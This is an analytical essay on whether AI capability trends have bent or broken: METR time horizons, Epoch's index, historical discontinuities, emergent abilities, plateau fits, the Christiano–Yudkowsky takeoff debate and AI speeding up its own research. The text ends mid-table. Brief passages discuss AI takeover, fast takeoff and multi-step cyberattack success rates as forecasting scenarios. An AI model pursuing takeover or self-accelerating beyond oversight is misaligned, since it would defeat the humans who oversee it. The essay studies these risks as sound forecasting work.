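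The results for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were 1.6, 1.9 and 1.8 times as high as the 174-day line predicted. If the trend had bent, that gap should have grown from April to November. Because it stayed roughly constant, it looks more like a small jump, or one low measurement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three models are too few to tell which, and a proper test has to use every model in the series.

The same figures are much better evidence that progress was fast. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew about 91-fold in 986 days, doubling every 151 days. Using the top of GPT-4's interval (6.9 minutes) and the bottom of Claude Opus 4.5's still gives a doubling every 213 days. A forecast made in February 2025 by extending the 174-day line would have been too low by less than a factor of two, which is useful whether or not the trend had bent.

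### Breaks counted in years

Five months ahead of trend is small by the standards of AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which collected historical breaks in technology to estimate how likely one is in AI. The research group measures a break by how many years of earlier progress arrive at once. Suppose a measure rose by two units a year until it reached 600, and five years later it stands at 800. The 200-unit rise equals 100 years of progress at the old pace, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a break of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation counts doublings instead of units. The invented fourfold jump is two doublings, or one year of earlier progress.

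AI Impacts calls a break substantial if it amounts to at least ten years of progress at once, and large if it amounts to at least 100. A break counts as robust if a researcher judged the new point clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. The method subtracts the years that have passed, so a century of stagnation followed by a century's progress all at once does not count as a break.

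The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. It found a substantial break in 20 of them, a large one in 15, and a large and robust one in 12 (32%). Nuclear weapons, for example, put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend.

That 32% is an upper bound. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the researchers started from around 90 suggestions of technologies that might have been discontinuous and looked for measures likely to contain a break. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately checked 50 technologies and found 12 "big" breaks. If a third of those would qualify as large and robust, the rate is 8%, and the essay says even this may be too high.

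Neither of the two AI cases had a substantial break. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so evenly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012, was also less than ten years ahead of trend. But a ten-year threshold is very hard to reach when a measure grows quickly. If the time horizon doubles every 174 days, ten years of progress is 21 doublings, so only a two-millionfold jump would count. A hundredfold jump overnight would surprise nearly everyone, but it wouldn't count because it equals only about three years of progress.

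Grace (2020) noticed in *Discontinuous progress in history* that breaks and bends often come together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a break. For example, the record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a break in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterward. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that after a break a forecaster should also doubt that the old growth rate will continue. Under AI Impacts' rule, researchers start a new, faster trend only at the third point, after two surprises in a row.

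The size of a break also depends on which curve the researcher expected to continue. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had 11 substantial breaks from a linear or exponential trend, but none from a hyperbola, which grows faster than an exponential. The *Great Eastern*, a gigantic ship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. The hyperbola fits the past better, but it implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. By many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about 40 years.

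Several breaks appeared because the measure had a threshold. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aircraft had been gaining speed and range for years, but none of that progress appeared in the transatlantic record until they could fly some 1,600 miles. Grace similarly argues that a ballistic missile has to be very fast to cross an ocean, so someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles.

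### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

AI researchers have had a similar argument about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then improved sharply. These breaks appear as model size or computing power increases, so they surprise people only when somebody trains a larger model.

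On another test, of whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the reason. But Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the design changes they had suggested, so a forecast that extended the flat trend would have been wrong.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a model has to produce *L* symbols, gets each one right with probability *p*, and earns a point only when all of them are right, its expected score is *p*^*L*. For an answer with five digits, steady progress then looks like this:

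| Chance that one digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The middle column falls evenly while the last one stays near zero and then shoots up. Small tests make the jump look sharper. At 40% per digit, a model that answers 100 questions has about a 36% chance of getting none right, which would make it seem to lack the ability. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not true, but the results still had the predicted shape.

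They checked the idea on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The jumps appeared when they required a perfect answer and disappeared when they counted wrong symbols. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also examined claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of these were measured with one of two all-or-nothing scores, an exact match or a correct multiple-choice answer.

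Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and called it incomplete. On six of their tasks, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer improved smoothly while accuracy stayed flat. But they could not yet use that probability to predict the model size at which accuracy would start to rise sharply.

Later work supports parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used continuous scores on two sets of exam questions, and performance still began to improve only after a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below a certain level. This is evidence against the view that scoring explains every case, though a threshold that researchers find afterwards is of limited use to a forecaster.

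*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes another kind of jump that remains. When researchers train the same model several times from random starting points, some runs acquire an ability and others don't. If the share of successful runs rises gradually with size, the average looks smooth, but a company that trains one model of each size will see a jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores and still finds abrupt changes in small models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) relays a third explanation, that larger models get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt and many seemingly new abilities follow from that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of new abilities as contested.

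A forecaster who sees an AI test score leap should check how the test awards points before concluding that progress has departed from its trend. But a break in an all-or-nothing score can matter even if the underlying progress is smooth. Suppose an attack on a computer network needs 20 correct steps in a row, and mistakes are independent. An AI system that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in 12% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time will succeed in 54%. Defenders who count only successful attacks will see a sudden jump, which they could anticipate by also measuring how often AI systems get each step right.

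## Has AI progress bent or broken since 2019?

METR's series of time horizons covers the whole period, since its oldest model is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019. In January 2026 METR calculated the doubling time over three parts of that period, using both its original 170 tasks and a new set of 228.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
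|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth is faster the later the series starts. An upward bend would produce this pattern, but so would a few low readings at the start of a period. The series has only three models from before 2023, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and METR joined their old results to the new series instead of running them on the new tasks.

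The new tasks account for some of the speed-up. They lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But the doubling time since 2024 was already 109 days on the original tasks, so most of the difference from 196 days existed before METR changed the tasks.

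*METR Time Horizons* treats the change as a bend, with time horizons growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing. Growth had not slowed by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, twelve times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier.

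### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it calculated horizons. The program that fits each model's curve of success against task length had been penalising steep curves. This made all the curves too shallow, which raised the estimated horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

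Losing the full 20% would cut Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 256, but it would lengthen the doubling time since the first GPT-4 only slightly, from 151 days to 159.

Other choices change the estimated level more. Excluding the tasks that METR has published lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR also recalculated the horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered the horizon to nine hours, even though such a model would be better than the real one, because fewer failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

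In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) adjusted the times humans took on tasks, which METR treats as exact. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the trend's slope. The slope could change if stronger programmers attempted the harder tasks, because METR's times would then understate the length of its long tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

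Short stretches of the series are much less reliable than the whole. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where most of the progress of 2025 took place. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the measurements cannot clearly separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, a main author of the original time-horizon paper also warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

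The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If an AI's ability grew at a constant rate, its time horizon would rise quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

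The uneven ruler seems to explain part of the fast growth of 2024. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 80 days. But it still doubled roughly every 100 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, well past the easy stretch. That is nearly twice the pace of the full series, and the uneven ruler does not explain it.

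### Why the series fades out at 16 hours

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The same day, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

To find a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. It has about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. METR had already called the set nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model passes almost every task, its estimated horizon depends largely on a few long tasks and the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

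METR also doesn't know very well how long its longest tasks take people. Where it had to estimate the time, about 80% of its estimates are probably within a factor of four of the truth. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, just as the highest of many noisy readings usually is. One rough correction for this would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

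The estimate of "at least 16 hours" therefore shows that the horizon grew past 12 hours, but not whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these measurements as getting harder to make. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR had added far longer tasks and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau in work that a computer can check, but it does not settle whether the doubling time has changed since January.

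### The bend in the capabilities index

Epoch AI's capabilities index gives the clearest sign of a bend. The best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025.

Ho and colleagues had found nearly the same bend with the statistical model behind the index. They describe the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

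score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b*(*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit uses no dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise in a straight line over time. They then tested for bends and found one in April 2024, when the slope for the best models rose from 0.352 units a year to 0.689.

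That ratio is 1.95, just short of the doubling that triggers an alarm in their test, and such alarms are often false. On its own this was weak evidence, but later data are more convincing. In a data insight with data to 1 September 2026, Epoch put growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. If the bend had been noise, growth should have returned to its old rate of about 8 points a year, leaving the index about 12 points lower after those two years. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 167 according to Epoch's page on the model, or 17 points more than GPT-5, released in August 2025.

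The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues also matched capabilities to METR's horizons and found that each extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. At that rate, the slope before April 2024 corresponds to a horizon that doubles every 195 days, and the later slope to one that doubles every 100 days. The agreement isn't fully independent, since the conversion uses METR's horizons and the two measures share many models, but the date and size of the bend come from the benchmarks alone.

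The bend also made forecasts too low, as in Ho and colleagues' back-test from September 2024. Every model that raised the record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem step by step before answering.

A stricter version of the same test starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a capability score of 1.81 in June 2024, and uses only the slope from before the bend. It predicts 2.21 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. OpenAI's o1 had already passed 2.21 in December 2024, so the forecaster would have been right about the direction but about eight months behind.

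### A second bend at Anthropic?

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Its main figure, quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The figure is based on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index and has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

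Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's broader estimate of about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Nearly all of that period came after the April 2024 bend, so this would be a second bend.

The change could also be a one-time jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that someone who looks only at public models can argue for a jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Anthropic's unreleased models make this harder to argue because they continue the faster growth. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

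Infobae reports that METR itself warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like a speed-up. METR also discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the work.

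Anthropic's figure and Epoch's steady 14 points a year can both be right. Epoch follows the best released model from any company, so it doesn't count models that Anthropic keeps to itself. A company catching up with its rivals also improves faster than the frontier does. If the trend for the whole frontier has bent again, the bend should appear in Epoch's index as companies release the models they have held back.

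### The case for a plateau

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. On this fit, progress was fastest on 6 June 2025, the curve's inflection point, and slowed after that.

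They also offered an explanation, in which a model's horizon is the product of two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base component covers what a model can do before it is trained to reason, and the reasoning component is zero for models without that training. Each follows its own S-curve, with fitted inflection points of 21 November 2024 for the base component and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning component. If this fit is right, larger models and more data drove growth at first, reasoning took over as those gains ran out, and progress will level off without another breakthrough on the same scale.

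A theorem in the paper makes the idea more general. It takes *k* technologies whose effects multiply, and gives each an S-curve whose inflection comes a fixed distance α after the previous one, where α is at least 2:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − α) × σ(*x* − 2α) × … × σ(*x* − *k*α)

*f* grows roughly like e^(*kx*) up to *x* = 0, which is before the first inflection. It then keeps growing, but at a falling rate, until the last inflection. After that, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

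The growth rate of *f* is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, and each part's rate is 1 − σ(*x* − *i*α). That rate is close to 1 well before the technology's inflection and close to 0 well after it. With three technologies, the growth rate of *f* therefore starts near 3 and falls in steps towards 2, then 1, then 0.

The theorem can explain how staggered technologies keep growth going for a while, but it cannot explain why METR's doubling times became shorter in 2024, because in the theorem growth can only slow down. The fitted two-part model can produce a speed-up because its reasoning term starts at 1 and adds almost nothing until reasoning becomes strong.

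Ge and colleagues compared five fits by their mean squared error. The square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Fit | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

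This ranking is poor evidence about the true shape, because Ge and colleagues minimised this error only for the single logistic curve and fitted the two-part models to individual passes and failures. The model with two exponentials, in the last row, can closely match METR's single exponential if its reasoning term is tiny, yet its error is eight times as large. All five errors were also measured on the data used to fit the models.

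### Testing the sigmoid on later models

A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection, so the fit implies a ceiling that later models can be checked against. Ge and colleagues do not report the ceiling, but it can be estimated from METR's original measurements. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The curve must have been at about 100 minutes at its inflection in early June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

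If the mean squared error over 15 models is 27, the squared errors add up to about 410, so no model can be more than about 20 minutes from the curve. The curve was therefore no higher than about 130 minutes at the time of Grok 4, and its ceiling is at most about 260 minutes, or 4.3 hours.

| Model | METR's reading | Compared with the highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 289 minutes | 1.1 times |
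| Claude Opus 4.6, new tasks | 719 minutes | 2.8 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early), new tasks | at least 960 minutes | at least 3.7 times |

METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 before the paper came out, but the uncertainty interval was so wide, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, that the measurement did little to contradict the curve.

The other two readings come from the new tasks, which raised o3's horizon by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%. Raising the highest possible ceiling by 55% as well gives about 6.7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeds that with 12 hours, and slightly exceeds it with 7 hours 11 minutes on unpublished tasks. However, METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, and half of 12 hours is below the adjusted ceiling, so Claude Opus 4.6 alone doesn't settle the question. A second model with a reading of at least 16 hours makes a ceiling anywhere near 4 hours very hard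 to defend.

The two-part model allows more growth. Its projections match METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Adding one doubling to the 173 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives about 350 minutes for June 2026. The reasoning component is then halfway up its curve, so the whole model should level off at around 700 minutes, or 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached that in February. This estimate is much rougher than the one for the single curve, and the change of tasks could account for a good part of the gap.

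So far, the plateau has not appeared at the date and height that the single curve implied. Ge and colleagues claimed only that it was plausible. They said they were not trying to establish a rigorous forecast, and they accept that exponential growth might continue. Anyone could also fit a new logistic curve with a higher ceiling to the newer models, and METR avoids such curves partly because the ceiling is easy to move. Whether growth will need another breakthrough is still an open question.

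### One test leaps while the index climbs

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation's reports, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score in the first months, at 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with software features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. Because this test set-up was different, 62.7% is the score to compare with earlier results.

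A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months looks like a break when measured in percentages, which compress progress near 0 and 100. The odds of success (successes per failure) avoid this distortion. They rose from 0.005 in March to 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September, doubling about every three weeks in both intervals, with no sign of a sudden jump between one model and the next. Three points are too few to establish a trend, however, and the models come from two companies. The test was also new, so there was no earlier trend to break.

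In the index model, a steady rise in general capability can make a single score leap. Suppose a benchmark has an α of 5, an invented value, and capability grows at 0.689 units a year. In six months, a score of 30% would rise to about 71%, but a score of 0.5% would rise only to about 3%. General progress alone could have raised the ARC-AGI-3 score from 0.5% to 62.7% only if α were about 17, which would mean that nearly all its tasks became solvable at almost the same level of capability. It seems more likely that the newer models also improved at this kind of task in particular, perhaps because developers worked on it.

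Such a gain has little effect on an index that combines dozens of benchmarks. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, Epoch's index rose by about 16 points a year, hardly faster than before. The choice of tasks also helps produce leaps. People who design a new benchmark look for tasks that current models fail, so there are usually a few tests with scores near zero. A forecaster who follows only the test with the most dramatic gains will keep seeing breaks in the trend.

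### Work that computers cannot mark

The horizons, the index and ARC-AGI-3 all depend on tasks with clear success criteria. Progress looks slower when measured on ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks on their own.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
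| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A METR-style success curve through the midpoints of the two ranges gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This is one doubling every five months, which is between METR's rates since 2019 and since 2023, and slower than its rate since 2024. The exact rate means little, because the calculation uses only four numbers and the March horizon lies outside the range of the tasks, but the October horizon is still far below 16 hours.

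Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts more weight on the 80% horizon. By that measure, OpenAI's agents improved far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's trend would predict. This is compatible with the rise in the 50% horizon. In March the agents' success rate nearly halved from the shorter tasks to the longer ones, while in October it fell by only about a quarter. When success depends less on task length, the 80% horizon is further below the 50% horizon, so agents can get better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

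Naam concludes that the well-known charts overstate what AI can do in practice. His case is strong on the level of AI's ability, and METR also says that its tasks are much cleaner than real work. His case is weaker on the rate of progress, because OpenAI's figures cover seven months, with no earlier period for comparison. They cannot show whether progress on real work has sped up, slowed down or stayed constant.

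The same problem affects judgement. In METR's November update, models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results show a weakness in late 2026, but nobody made the same measurements in 2024.

### Where each measure points

| Measure | Most likely shape | Main doubt |
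|---|---|---|
| METR's horizons, 2019 to February 2026 | Upward bend around 2024 | Few early models, changed tasks |
| METR's horizons above 16 hours | Neither can be shown | Too few long tasks |
| Epoch's index | Upward bend in April 2024, nearly straight since | Choice of benchmarks |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | Second upward bend, possibly a jump | One company, redacted evidence |
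| ARC-AGI-3 | Very fast growth, no break shown | No earlier trend |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Growth, no bend shown | Seven months of data |

Whether a trend line bends depends partly on its scale. If an extra hour of human working time added less difficulty for AI on METR's longest tasks than on its shortest, a steady rise in ability would look like a speed-up. The index has a similar weakness, because one unit of capability may not mean the same thing on easy and hard benchmarks. The 2024 bend is credible mainly because it appears at about the same time and size on two scales built in different ways.

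A break is easier to recognise than a bend on any scale, but none of the broad measures clearly shows one. The best candidate is the step at Claude Mythos in Anthropic's public models, but the unreleased models that came after it fit a bend better than a break.

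## What keeps AI progress on trend, and what could break it?

A line fitted to past progress doesn't explain why progress should continue at the same rate. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year over their whole data set. Extending that line to October 2028 gives a time horizon of 17 weeks, a forecast they call naive because it ignores what drives the trend. The line also averages over the bend in April 2024, when progress sped up. By their conversion from capability to horizon, three more years at the earlier pace would multiply the horizon by about 50, while the later pace would multiply it by about 2,000. A forecaster choosing between these paces has to ask what caused the progress and whether those causes will continue.

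### Why a crowded field might move smoothly

Much AI progress comes from many people making small improvements, and a sum of many small things varies proportionally less than its parts. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of independent advances, and the size of each has a standard deviation equal to its average. With four advances a year, a typical year will be off the average by about 50%. With 100, it will be off by about 10%. Averaging doesn't help if one idea supplies most of the progress, so this argument only works if big ideas are rare.

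Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave an economic reason why even a big idea might not break the trend. A slightly worse version of an invention is easier to build, so somebody will usually build it first. If the worse version is nearly as useful, it will have changed the world before the better one arrives. The same reasoning applies to investment. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train one that would only transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

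Christiano, an AI safety researcher, turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy was growing at 3% or 4%. He calls this a slow takeoff, where "takeoff" is the period in which AI's effects go from modest to overwhelming.

Three years later, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the essay almost line by line. Christiano expected more spending to make progress steadier, because it is easier to improve something nobody has spent much on. He guessed that AI research then cost about $10 billion a year and would eventually cost trillions, by which point the easy gains would be gone. He said he would move towards the opposing view if an industry that had spent $100 billion in its whole history spent $1 trillion in a single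 year.

### Yudkowsky's counterexamples

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the argument goes wrong when it moves from technology to effects. He argues that an earlier design can contain 95% of the ideas and have almost none of the impact. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower than the Flyer. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but have come nowhere near reaching the Moon.

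His example of a nuclear pile shows how a gradual change can have an abrupt effect. In a pile, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If every 1,000 splits cause 999 more, the reaction dies out, but if they cause 1,001, it will be about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 generations. An engineer who gradually improves the pile from 999 to 1,001 will see little happen until the number passes 1,000, when the reaction will start to grow exponentially.

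Yudkowsky cites two DeepMind programs as AI examples. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes so well that it shocked researchers in the field, who had already been surprised by the first AlphaFold.

Christiano thinks AlphaGo was a smaller jump than it looked. Before DeepMind arrived, a single programmer could set the standard in computer Go, so DeepMind's entry meant a sudden rise in spending. Even then, he thought the jump was worth only a few years of progress. He would check this by plotting playing strength against time and research spending, though he admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail. In a further discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky some days later, he asked whether neural networks produced a noticeable jump in a graph of chess programs' quality. The chess ratings that AI Impacts collected are smooth, which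 supports his view. He guessed that AlphaFold 2's economic value was fairly small, and he would be surprised by research that turned out to be worth far more than it cost.

The chimpanzee example is harder to dismiss than the others because it is the only one about general intelligence itself. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas AI developers select for usefulness all the time and will therefore exploit general intelligence while it is still weak. Yudkowsky countered that if evolution got from apes to humans with few new genes and without aiming for it, then a small change in design can bring very broad abilities, and AI developers might stumble on such a change too. Both could be right. Developers will probably use a weak general intelligence as soon as they have one, but we can't infer from this how long the weak stage will last.

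Yudkowsky also questions whether heavy spending on a field reaches the approaches that matter. At the time of the Wright Flyer, people spent a lot on transport but very little on machines like the Flyer. A trillion dollars of AI research could likewise leave some unusual approach nearly unexplored until one team tries it. Christiano doubts that AI has many such neglected approaches, since much the same methods work for every use.

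Yudkowsky picked these cases because they were abrupt, and large, robust breaks were a minority even in AI Impacts' collection. The cases still show, as he intended, that gradual changes in design don't guarantee gradual changes in effects, and that point doesn't depend on breaks being common. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano himself puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

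A later exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky shows how hard it is to use new results in this argument. Yudkowsky thought that EfficientZero, a program reported to learn Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, might refute Christiano's view outright. He then had trouble finding out how many frames its predecessor, MuZero, would have needed, which one must know to tell how big the jump was.

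### What each of them expected to see

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Income from AI coding assistants | Quickly reaches a modest level, under $10 million a year, then doubles every year | Could stagnate for five years or leap within two |
| World economy before AI takes over | Very likely grows by 10% in some year | Probably stays on trend, because regulation blocks most uses |
| The system that finally transforms the world | Earlier systems could do practically the same things | Perhaps no close forerunner earned a trillion dollars |

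Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree much more about the end than about the years before it. In a comment on the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that both of them would forecast the near future by extending straight trend lines for as long as there were any to extend. Several years of smooth progress are therefore weak evidence for Christiano's view. For example, if he thought smooth progress over some period was 90% likely and Yudkowsky thought it was 70% likely (invented figures), observing it would give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in Christiano's favor.

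Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one clean disagreement, which Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. OpenAI and Google both reported gold-level results in July 2025, and a comment under the post says that Christiano confirmed the outcome. A likelihood ratio of two is weak evidence, but Christiano had said in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also said that the bet would reveal little about trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extend, or about crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving.

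World output, which Christiano uses for his main prediction, is slow to reflect growth in AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could grow steadily for years with little effect on the whole economy. Suppose that AI makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. The whole economy grows by 3.1% in the first year, 4.4% in the fifth and 30% in the tenth. AI's growth rate stays the same throughout, but a forecaster who looks only at total output will see an abrupt acceleration.

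### When AI does the research

AI's own contribution to AI research is the most likely cause of faster progress than the trend predicts. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a scenario in which an early coding assistant does 1% of the work of creating a new AI, later systems do 2%, 5% or 50%, and a final one does all of it. If AI does its share instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, automating 1% of the work makes research 1.01 times as fast, 50% makes it twice as fast, 90% ten times and 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes at the end, even if the automated share rises steadily.

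Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about roughly this when Yudkowsky asked whether slow journal editors would count against a doubling of research speed. Christiano answered that he meant the output of the whole system, including any real bottlenecks.

Faster research also has to outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose the last doubling of AI's ability took *T* months. The next doubling needs *h* times as much research work, because people use up the easy ideas first. AI systems of doubled ability, however, get through *s* times as much research work per month. The next doubling then takes

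*T* × *h*/*s*

months. Progress accelerates if *s* is greater than *h*, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if *s* is smaller. This table starts from a doubling that took 12 months.

| Extra work per doubling (*h*) | Gain in research speed (*s*) | Months for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |
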